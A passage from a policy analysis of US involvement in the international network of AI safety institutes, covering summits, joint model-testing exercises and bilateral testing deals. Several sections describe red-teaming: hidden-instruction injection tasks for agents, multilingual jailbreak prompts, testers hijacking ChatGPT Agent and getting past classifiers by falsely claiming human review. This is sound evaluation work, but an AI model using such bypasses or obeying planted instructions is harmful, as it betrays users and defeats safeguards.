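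Kratsios supported some regulation. He told the delegates that people would not trust AI without policies to protect the public, including some regulations, and that the administration wanted Congress to write a national framework covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers. He preferred that each country make its own rules for particular uses and industries.

The United States offered trade as its alternative to global governance. Kratsios urged countries to seek "AI sovereignty" by buying the best available technology and running it within their own borders, and told them that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic. To help, the White House announced a plan to fit foreign companies' products into American export packages, technical volunteers from the Peace Corps, and new loans and financing, including a fund at the World Bank. It also listed an initiative by NIST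 and CAISI to develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. CAISI's part in the American programme at the summit was thus to supply standards that would make American products easier to trust and sell.

In the same speech, Kratsios said that the United States wanted to work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards". Lutnick had told CAISI to ensure American dominance of global standards. The two aims are compatible if dominance means that other countries choose American technology, and with it American standards. Kratsios said that the country would win "on the merits". But a foreign official who had read Lutnick's statement might reasonably have doubted Kratsios's assurance.

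### Signing in New Delhi after refusing in Paris

Despite the speech, the United States signed the summit's closing text, the Delhi Declaration, as did China, the European Union and every other G7 member. Brookings analysts noted that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. They thought the US signature might show some openness to such cooperation, even as Washington rejected binding rules and new international bodies.

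This reading is plausible and agrees with what CAISI was doing in the network. But the voluntary wording cannot be the whole explanation, since the Paris declaration was not binding either. The two declarations differed more in subject than in legal force. The Paris text dealt with ethics, inclusion and the environment, themes American officials had been complaining about for a year. The Delhi text is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and India's goal of wide adoption was close to what Kratsios had come to promote.

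The signature also committed the United States to very little on safety. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, found that the declaration was largely aspirational, borrowed much of its language from earlier UN resolutions and did not mention frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations had both dealt with the risks of such models. AI companies also made milder promises in New Delhi than in Seoul in 2024, where they had agreed to set limits on acceptable risk and not to release models they could not keep within those limits. In New Delhi they offered to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages.

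France and India also helped move the summits away from safety. France had already changed the theme to "action", and India chose "impact" because it wanted developing countries to gain from the technology. Kratsios welcomed the new names but doubted that they were "much more than cosmetic", so the White House did not consider the matter settled. The shift is better described as American policy converging with the hosts' priorities than as Washington imposing its agenda.

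UK AISI had said the network's members would meet during the summit to compare what they had learned and agree on priorities. No record shows whether they met or whether an American attended. When UK AISI reported on the network's work five months later, it mentioned the February article about San Diego but no meeting in New Delhi.

### The safety report that Washington did not back

Shortly before the summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it carries and how to manage them. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned the series. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it and has full responsibility for its content, and UK AISI helps run the secretariat.

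More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise Bengio. The published list includes China and all nine of the network's other members, but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. It had backed the first edition, which named the Commerce Department.

This absence is harder to explain than the one in Paris a year earlier, because the administration was no longer new and had read the drafts. Backing the report would have committed it to little. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. It also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

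The administration gave no public reason for not backing the second International AI Safety Report. The report was limited to risks that arise from the most capable models and omitted the first edition's treatment of bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, so objections to topics that officials considered ideological seem a less likely explanation. It kept cyberattacks and biological weapons, which Lutnick told CAISI to study, as well as chapters on losing control of AI, on jobs and on human autonomy, some of which Kratsios might have called speculative. The administration may simply have disliked the idea of an international report on AI risk. Brookings noted that the administration had criticised multilateral organisations broadly and left several of them.

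The practical loss was limited because American experts contributed to the report anyway. Its reviewers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and many of its writers and senior advisers work at American universities. But the report lacked the support of the government with the most direct access to those companies. In the same month, the US government endorsed the network's list of good testing practices, so it was willing to agree with other countries on how to measure AI even though it would not join them in a public account of the dangers.

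### Seoul and the summer of 2026

The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026, during the ICML conference, with people from industry and civil society. UK AISI listed the United States among the network's ten members but did not say which members attended.

The indirect signs of US participation in the meeting are mixed. The members completed their first guidance document around that time, and it builds on NIST guidance, so it drew on American work whether or not any Americans attended. But the three institutes that UK AISI named as having published essays on questions left open in San Diego were those of Singapore, Canada and France. CAISI may have been absent, may have attended but said little, or may have lacked the staff to write an essay. The lack of a permanent leader, which the Associated Press reported in November, can reduce a country's role in a technical network even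 if nobody decides to reduce it.

Meanwhile, American diplomacy on AI was concentrating on China. On 16 July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented a 2 September statement by the G20's innovation ministers as the start of an American response. The ministers, including China's, agreed on policies to promote innovation and train workers. Brookings titled an August briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

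Although the administration rejected global governance, it accepted some joint texts, such as the G20 statement and the Delhi Declaration. The texts it accepted were about innovation and adoption, while those it turned down, the Paris statement and the safety report, dealt with ethics or risk.

### Talks with China

US contact with China complicates that pattern because it was about risk. In May 2026 the two governments said they would work together on guardrails for AI but gave few details (The Next Web, 2026). Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September, Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of the most advanced models to be at the top of the agenda, alongside the protection of intellectual property. Axios then reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the US government had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for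 the two countries to communicate about AI incidents.

The incident channel is outside the network's work because China is not a member, although the network's founders had listed monitoring accidents among their possible joint activities. The United States chose to deal with China, its main rival, directly, leader to leader. This is consistent with the hope Kratsios expressed in New Delhi that AI would be an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy".

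Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a narrower account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this.

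The evidence for an agreement on human control is therefore weak. Bessent spoke of military decisions and the Chinese government of AI in general, so the two sides may not have had the same promise in mind. Without a text, neither can hold the other to a promise. The talks do show that the administration was prepared to discuss AI risk with another government at the highest level, nine months after Kratsios had criticised international forums for dwelling on it.

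### Trump's remarks in the autumn

Trump's own language changed over the same weeks. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management and added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

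The last remark is the most useful of the three because Trump made it to other governments. He accepted that there are dangers, which he had not done in September, and rejected the remedy that many of those governments prefer. The position on regulation that Vance took in Paris had therefore lasted 21 months. Trump had become less dismissive of risk, but none of these remarks committed the government to anything, and he had changed his tone twice in ten weeks and might do so again.

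### Britain's proposed compact

The administration faced a new test at the end of November, when British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*.

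The US response to the compact was still unknown in early December. The principle of human control should be the easiest part to accept, since Bessent had just claimed a version of it as an achievement of the talks with Xi. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder, because enforcing them would require the kind of regulation that Trump had told foreign leaders he opposed. American officials could cite the Delhi Declaration as a precedent for signing a voluntary compact, or Kratsios's speech as a reason to refuse if Britain wants binding duties.

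## The joint tests and who took part

The published reports on joint tests are a better guide than attendance lists to how much work each member of the network did. A government can attend a meeting by sending one official for a day, but to take part in a joint test, its experts have to agree on a method with foreign colleagues, run the tests or check the answers, and often put their names to a report.

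The network has published three joint tests, all between November 2024 and July 2025. US AISI helped lead the pilot in November 2024 and gave some help with one half of the February 2025 test. There is no record of it taking part in the July 2025 test of AI agents.

The members ran these tests to learn why competent institutes get different results from the same model and what they would have to agree on beforehand to get the same results. None of the tests was meant to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

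| | Pilot | February test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | November 2024 | February 2025, full report in June | July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two as everyday agents, two for cybersecurity, all unnamed |
| Subject | Maths, reading and skill in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud; cybersecurity |
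| US part | Co-leader | Input on the cybersecurity analysis | None recorded |

### The pilot

In October and November 2024, experts from US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model, and met every week to compare notes. They used public question sets. GSM8K consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the given text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The three institutes acknowledged in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that these sets were probably too easy to tell good models apart. They accepted this because they were studying the process of testing.

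On GSM8K, Llama got 89.9% right in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the British one and 96.4% in the American one. Its measured error rate was almost three times as high in Singapore's test as in the American one, although all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples.

The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the difference to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how much text they let the model write while it reasoned. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score.

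The difference in scores on SQuAD 2.0 was harder to resolve because no team had made a mistake. US AISI got an F1 score of 82.7, Singapore's institute 77.5 and UK AISI 73.3. F1 combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gave. The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning.

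Both approaches are legitimate, but they measure different things. The American score is closer to what the model can do when testers work to get the best out of it, while the British score is closer to what it does with little help. The difference matters little in a reading test, but in a test of hacking or biology, the institute that tries less hard will report the model as less dangerous. The members discussed publishing a range of scores from different levels of effort instead of a single number.

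US AISI also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. US AISI had written its worked examples in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, and they made testing in different languages the subject of the next exercise.

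The pilot was more of a joint effort than the test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that US AISI and UK AISI reported the same week. In the pilot, they ran the same tests and compared the results line by line, whereas, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), they ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude.

### The February test

At the network's launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce said the pilot would lead to a broader exercise before the Paris summit. The United States seems to have been expected to help lead that exercise. Slides by South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, apparently from spring 2025, list the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan as the leaders of the joint testing work as of November 2024. When the results came out in February, the leaders were Singapore, Japan and Britain.

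Singapore and Japan led the larger half, which tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The members started with 699 English prompts in five categories of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated these, partly by machine, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Native speakers checked the translations.

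Singapore's institute ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two models whose weights anyone can download. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether the tested model had refused. The institutes then reviewed the answers in the languages their own people knew, and the human verdict counted when it differed from the judge model's. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up changed the results.

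In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the full report on this half, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, both in Japanese and Mandarin and in languages with less training data. No language fell more than about 10 to 15% behind English. The models were best at refusing to help violate intellectual property and worst at resisting jailbreaks. In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

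Mixed answers like these are hard for a judge model to mark. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the network's reports to establish what each member had done. They note that the judge disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). A lack of training data may explain the high rate in Telugu but hardly explains the one in Japanese. The Japanese reviewers may have been stricter, which would be difficult to detect because most languages had only a few reviewers.

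The results for the two models are anonymous and come from a single run in each language, so they are little help in deciding which model to trust. They are more useful to testers. Vij and colleagues recommended rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally, trying several judge models, and running each test more than once.

Britain led the other half, on cybersecurity. UK AISI ran Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks and on a set that France had developed, with translations into Korean and Japanese, making about 130,800 attempts in total. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on instructions and software in advance, and found that this saved time when they compared findings.

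The American contribution was to this half. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary released for the Paris meeting, credits "input and analysis from members, including Australia, the US, Singapore and the European Commission". A slightly different version published by Singapore's institute credits only the United States and Singapore. Neither version explains what the Americans did, which could have ranged from making a few comments on a call to spending days reading transcripts.

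### The agent test

In July 2025 the network published a joint testing exercise on AI agents, which use software tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. It was the largest the members had run, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain the part on cybersecurity.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe three kinds of task that the agents faced:

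- **Harmful requests.** The user asks for something plainly wrong, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
- **Hidden instructions.** The user asks for something innocent, but a file that the agent opens along the way contains an order to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent should do the task and ignore the order.
- **Careless requests.** The user asks for something innocent that could go wrong, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password. The agent should ask, or leave the password out.

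There were 158 tasks in English, half on leaks and half on fraud. The members translated them into eight other languages, bringing the total to about 1,500. Most came from public collections, but Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. All the tools were simulated, so nothing an agent did could affect the real world. This made the test safe but less realistic, and the members warned that an agent may behave differently if it can tell it is in a simulation.

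Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. The members used two main measures. The pass rate is the share of all tasks that human reviewers marked as passed. The discrepancy rate is how often a judge model disagrees with a human about whether the agent passed, excluding tasks the human could not mark either way, for instance because of a technical failure.

As an invented example, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Human reviewers pass 45, fail 45 and cannot mark the other 10, so the pass rate is 45%. The judge model disagrees with the humans on 18 of the 90 tasks they marked, so the discrepancy rate is 20%.

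The discrepancy rate does not show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. If the judge passed 15 tasks that the humans had failed and failed 3 that they had passed, it would count 57 passes where the humans counted 45, and the agent would look safer than it was. If the 18 disagreements were split evenly, both would count 45 passes despite disagreeing on one task in five.

In the real test, the average discrepancy rate was about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Both were more lenient than the humans in most languages, so a tester who relied on them alone would have overestimated the agents' safety. The worse judge was a smaller model whose developer says it supports only English, yet the members had it mark tasks in nine languages. The members concluded that judge models can give a rough indication but cannot yet replace people.

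The pass rates were low, averaging about 40% in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. In the language half of the February test, which involved only conversation, the best results for some combinations of model and risk reached about 99%. The members thought this might mean models are less safe as agents than in conversation, but the two tests used different models and tasks.

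The pass rate also depends on more than safety. An agent that refused everything would pass all the harmful requests and fail all the innocent ones. An agent that tried to help with a careless request but could not work the tools would also fail. Part of the low score therefore reflects poor tool use or excessive caution, which is why the members recommended recording how an agent fails and reading its reasoning. The reasoning may also show that an agent planned something harmful but failed to do it.

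In the cybersecurity part, UK AISI, Australia's institute and the EU AI Office tested two open models on sets of public hacking exercises, varying the test settings to see which affected the results. Some settings mattered for one model but not the other. The testers also found that faults in the test environment had interfered with some of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do. They advised trying settings on a few tasks before a full test and checking that each task can be solved.

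The EU AI Office had become much more active by July. In February it was recorded as giving input on the discussions and the cybersecurity analysis, about the same role as the American institute. In July it was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The EU office, whose rules worry Washington, was therefore gaining practice in testing while the American institute was absent.

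### Nine participants or ten?

Seah and colleagues list nine participants in the agent test: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Vij and colleagues list the same nine for the language half of the February test. The United States is the only network member missing from both lists. Two pages by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), also leave it out.

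Japan AISI's July 2025 notice, *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, announced both reports and gave a different number of participating countries, ten, without naming them.

The cybersecurity half of the February test probably explains the difference. Vij and colleagues covered only the language half, so their list would leave out a member that helped only with cybersecurity. Counting the United States, the February test had ten participants. Adan and colleagues, who recorded each member's role, also counted ten in February, and nine in July. Japan's institute co-led the February test and would have known about the American help.

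Alternatively, whoever wrote the notice may have been thinking of the network's total membership, which is also ten. Either way, the notice is weak evidence that the United States took part in the agent test, because the reports it links to name nine participants. The United States therefore missed the whole agent test and the language half of the February test, but it took part in the February test's cybersecurity half.

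Adan and colleagues' records also show how much the members' roles differed:

| Member | Pilot | February test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Contributed | No recorded part |
| Japan | Not named | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Not named | Ran tests | Ran tests |
| France | Not named | Contributed | Ran tests |
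| South Korea | Not named | Contributed | Ran tests |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Contributed | Ran tests |
| Canada | Not named | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Not named | Contributed | Contributed |

The label "contributed" covers very different amounts of work. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks, translated the material into Kiswahili and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. The United States has the same label for February, but its input is not specified. Japan led in February and did less in July, so a smaller role in one exercise does not necessarily mean that a government is losing interest.

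Being listed as a participant also does not mean having a say in the method. Adan and colleagues argue that the members who led each exercise also ran the models and decided how to score them, while others supplied material. Singapore's institute ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. By this reasoning, the United States lost influence over the method as well as a place on the list when it stopped leading. Its experts had influenced how the members tested models in the pilot, but by July the British and Singaporean institutes were deciding that.

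The lists could also leave out real help. In the pilot, seven members gave "input" and the leads named none of them. Adan and colleagues caution that a member without a recorded role may still have had one. American experts may have commented on a draft of the agent test or discussed its results in Vancouver, where the United States attended the network's meeting. They are unlikely to have done much more, because the agent report credits even small jobs such as checking another institute's marks.

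### Why the United States dropped out

The decline in US participation began before the institute was renamed. Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025, four months after the United States had gone from leading a test to helping with half of one. Work on the agent test had probably also begun before the announcement, since Korea AISI's slides show it scheduled from April to July. The new mandate might have kept CAISI from joining late, but it cannot explain why US AISI did not take part from the start.

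The change of president fits the dates better, though not perfectly. Trump took office only three weeks before the February results came out. The members must have started translating thousands of prompts well before he took office, so US AISI may have given up its leading role while Biden was still president. The reason could be innocent, since the test was about languages and Japan, which took over as a leader, had a relevant set of questions.

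Another possibility is that US AISI expected trouble. A week after the San Francisco meeting, Hersey (2024) was already asking, in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, whether concerns about the American institute's future would hamper joint work.

After the inauguration, the administration reportedly cancelled US AISI's trip to Paris, which Reuters' sources blamed on the transition at the Commerce Department. Korea AISI's slides list the change of US administration among the developments affecting the network. They also describe the network's chair as undecided from the Paris summit until July, although US AISI had been given the post at the launch. While US AISI could not tell its partners whether it would remain chair, it was in a poor position to promise them months of work.

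Staff losses and the departure of US AISI's director probably made this worse. At the time of the Paris summit, the institute had no director to commit its experts to a new project or defend the expense to new political leaders. It is unclear how many of the people who worked on the pilot stayed.

But a shortage of people cannot be the whole explanation, because a small contribution took only a few people. Adan and colleagues count about four credited authors from Kenya in the agent test, four from the EU AI Office and three from Japan. According to Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (March 2026), the US institute has about 60 staff, the same as the EU AI Office and twice as many as Japan's own institute, while UK AISI has about 200. The report still uses the US institute's old name, so its US staff figure may be out of date. Even with half as many staff, though,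 the US institute could have spared three people if taking part had been a priority.

A preference for national security work would explain the US role in the February test, but it fits the agent test less well. US AISI had just begun to lead the government's task force on the security risks of AI, and it helped with the cybersecurity half of the February test but not the language half. The agent test also had a part on cybersecurity, one of the risks Lutnick told CAISI to study, yet the United States had no recorded role in it.

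American officials may have thought that public hacking exercises on open models would teach them little that they could not learn from their own tests, some of which used unreleased models. If so, their absence reflected a reasonable judgement about the value of this test rather than about the network.

There is little sign that the United States deliberately decided to stay out of the joint testing, though it is possible. Officials could have used Trump's review of Biden-era work to stop it, but neither his order nor Lutnick's later statement mentioned the testing. The members credited the United States with help on the February test three weeks into Trump's term. American officials also went to the Vancouver meeting where the members presented the agent test, though they could easily have skipped the meeting.

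US AISI therefore most likely dropped out of the agent test because of disruption at the institute. It had no director and an uncertain future in the spring of 2025, when the members were planning the work. By the time CAISI had a name and a mandate, the test was nearly finished. This explanation rests mostly on timing, however, and the evidence would look the same if the Commerce Department had given an unpublished instruction to withdraw.

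### No network test since July 2025

A later test would help settle the matter, since CAISI would have had to choose whether to join under its new mandate, but the network has not published one. Adan and colleagues found only the three exercises when they checked in October 2026. Japan AISI's report for the year to March 2026 lists the network's meetings, including one in New Delhi that February, but no further exercise. When UK AISI described the members' work after the Seoul meeting in July 2026, it reported a new guidance document but no new test.

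The members completed three joint exercises in the network's first eight months, then published none in the following fifteen. The other members also stopped, at least as a group, so it would be misleading to single out the United States for staying out of joint testing since it renamed its institute. CAISI went on testing models outside the network's exercises.

The South Korean and Singaporean institutes carried on by themselves, testing whether agents leak sensitive data during everyday work. They reported on the test in January 2026 in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The agent test had also covered data leakage, but the two institutes wanted tasks closer to real use. They chose 12 routine jobs, such as setting up a new employee, and covered five kinds of risk. One was that an agent might not understand that a document fit for colleagues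 may not be fit for outsiders, according to the fuller report by Singapore AISI (2026).

The United States did not take part in that test, which is unsurprising because it was a project between two other countries. The United States had its own partner in Britain for this kind of work.

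## Testing agreements with single countries

After dropping out of the network's exercises, the United States kept working with Britain on model testing. But there is little sign that it moved the network's work into agreements with single countries. Its partnership with Britain is older than the network, and the deals it later signed with Japan and South Korea are not known to have led to a joint test.

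### The 2024 agreement with Britain

Gina Raimondo and her British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, which the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises. In UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan said the two institutes would develop "an interoperable programme of work", meaning that each could use the other's methods and results. The US Department of Commerce announced that the institutes intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

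They soon began testing models before their public release. They reported on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in December.

US AISI and UK AISI published their o1 results in one report, but they had not agreed on a common test. US AISI gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best older model the institute used for comparison. UK AISI used its own set of 47 challenges, many of them unpublished. The model solved 36% of those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, against 46% for the best older model.

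### Attacking real products in 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described security work that CAISI and UK AISI had done on their products. CAISI had examined ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Its testers combined these with hidden instructions, like those in the network's agent test, and hijacked the agent about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

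UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave the testers access that outsiders do not normally get, including to versions with some protections switched off.

Anthropic let both institutes test its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request. They also found a more general way to disguise harmful exchanges, and Anthropic redesigned part of its defences as a result.

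CAISI did this work in the same summer that the network published its agent test, in which no American role is recorded. The network's members were studying how to test agents, while CAISI attacked a product that people were using and found faults the company could fix. American officials deciding where to assign a small staff could reasonably have preferred CAISI's work.

By that summer the American institute clearly had people who could test agents, so lack of skill does not explain why it stayed out of the network's test.

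The 2025 work was also less open. In 2024 the institutes published their own report with scores, but similar joint reports are hard to find after late 2024. The fullest accounts in 2025 came from the companies, which chose what to disclose and wrote mainly about flaws they had already fixed.

### The Technology Prosperity Deals

In the autumn of 2025 the Trump administration signed Technology Prosperity Deals, a series of science and technology agreements with allies. The deals cover AI and other subjects such as quantum computing, and each has a clause on CAISI and the partner's institute.

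| Partner | Signed | Work planned for the two institutes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18 September 2025 | Best practices in measurement and standards for AI models; better understanding of the most advanced models; exchange of staff | US paused the deal in December 2025; talks resumed in early 2026 |
| Japan | 28 October 2025 | Best practices in measurement; industry standards; better understanding of advanced models and of AI in particular sectors | By March 2026, cooperation on biotechnology and medicine supplies |
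| South Korea | Late October 2025 | Measurement and "standards innovation", according to the White House | Working group agreed in February 2026 |

The agreement with Britain is the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, and the agreement with Japan is the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). In the AI sections of both, the word "safety" appears only in the name of Japan's institute. The shared mission with Britain is "to promote secure AI innovation", and with Japan it is to promote innovation through a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". Unlike the 2024 agreement with Britain, neither text includes a plan for a joint test.

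Japan signed a text about "advancing and refocusing" its institute's partnership with CAISI. The text that Britain signed has only "advancing", so Britain did not agree to a change of direction. The White House nevertheless announced in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the British partnership. British negotiators may have resisted the word, or nobody may have thought about it until Japan's deal a month later.

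In 2025, the partnership between the American and Korean AI testing institutes became a small part of a trade relationship. In the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), officials said that the partnerships with both countries would turn to measurement and standards, as part of a plan for coordinated AI exports and stronger technology protections. The Asia Business Daily (2025), relaying the Korean science ministry, likewise emphasized an "innovation-friendly" policy framework and AI technology exports.

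None of these agreements is legally binding. The British and Japanese texts also commit no money, and either side can leave by giving notice. Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told the American Institute of Physics that the Asian deals have much in common with non-binding documents from earlier administrations, such as statements on quantum research. The form is therefore ordinary, and the lack of obligations is not evidence that this administration takes the partnerships less seriously.

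### The pause in the British deal

Unusually, the British deal would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement between the two countries. In December 2025 the United States paused the deal because of concerns about Britain's digital regulation and food standards (Smout, 2025, *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*). Britain had just decided to keep its 2% tax on the revenues of large digital companies. One British official called the pause "hardball negotiating" (City AM, *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*).

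Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks restarted in February 2026, but that the two governments still disagreed about the digital tax and online safety rules that October. A dispute over tax and food was holding up the clause on the testers' partnership, although nobody had complained about the testers.

The pause probably did them little harm. The two governments did not intend the memorandum to alter their existing agreements, so the 2024 agreement still stood. On 12 October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* mentioned the American body, under its latest name, among the institute's partners in three years of testing and research. This is good evidence that the relationship continued, though it does not show how much testing the two had done together since the pause.

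The Japanese deal took effect on signature and had no such trouble. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) reports follow-up under the deal that includes cooperation on biotechnology and pharmaceutical supply chains. South Korea and the United States agreed to set up a working group on seven subjects, including AI, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). The State Department, not CAISI, leads the American side.

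### What an unpublished partnership can prove

A signed agreement is good evidence that two governments wanted to be seen working together on a subject at the time, but it is no evidence that anyone tested a model. Evidence of testing would be a report, a named contribution or an account from a company whose product was tested. All three exist for Britain, at least up to September 2025. For Japan and South Korea, there are only the agreements and some plans for carrying them out.

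But the lack of a public record is weaker evidence of inactivity for work between two countries than for the network's exercises. The network's members publish lists of who took part in each exercise, so when the United States is missing from a list, it most likely did little or nothing. Two institutes that work together privately publish no such list, and they often have reason not to report their work, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to the people the safeguards should stop. CAISI's experts may have worked with Japanese or Korean colleagues without saying so.

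NIST's count of more than 40 CAISI evaluations has the same weakness, because it does not show how many, if any, involved a foreign partner.

### American models and British testers

CAISI's most valuable agreements are with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with US AISI from 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. CAISI can therefore examine models that most of the network's members see only after release.

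Some other members have their own arrangements with AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has tested leading companies' models before release and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In June 2026 South Korea's institute agreed with OpenAI to share evaluation methods and develop tests that reflect the Korean language. South Korea was the fourth country to make such an agreement, after the United States, Britain and Japan, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026).

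In 2026 the White House began deciding who could get access to American models, and when. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August the administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

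On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Trump had met Andy Burnham in New York two days earlier. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The administration said it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

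Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second model in a month the company had not submitted.

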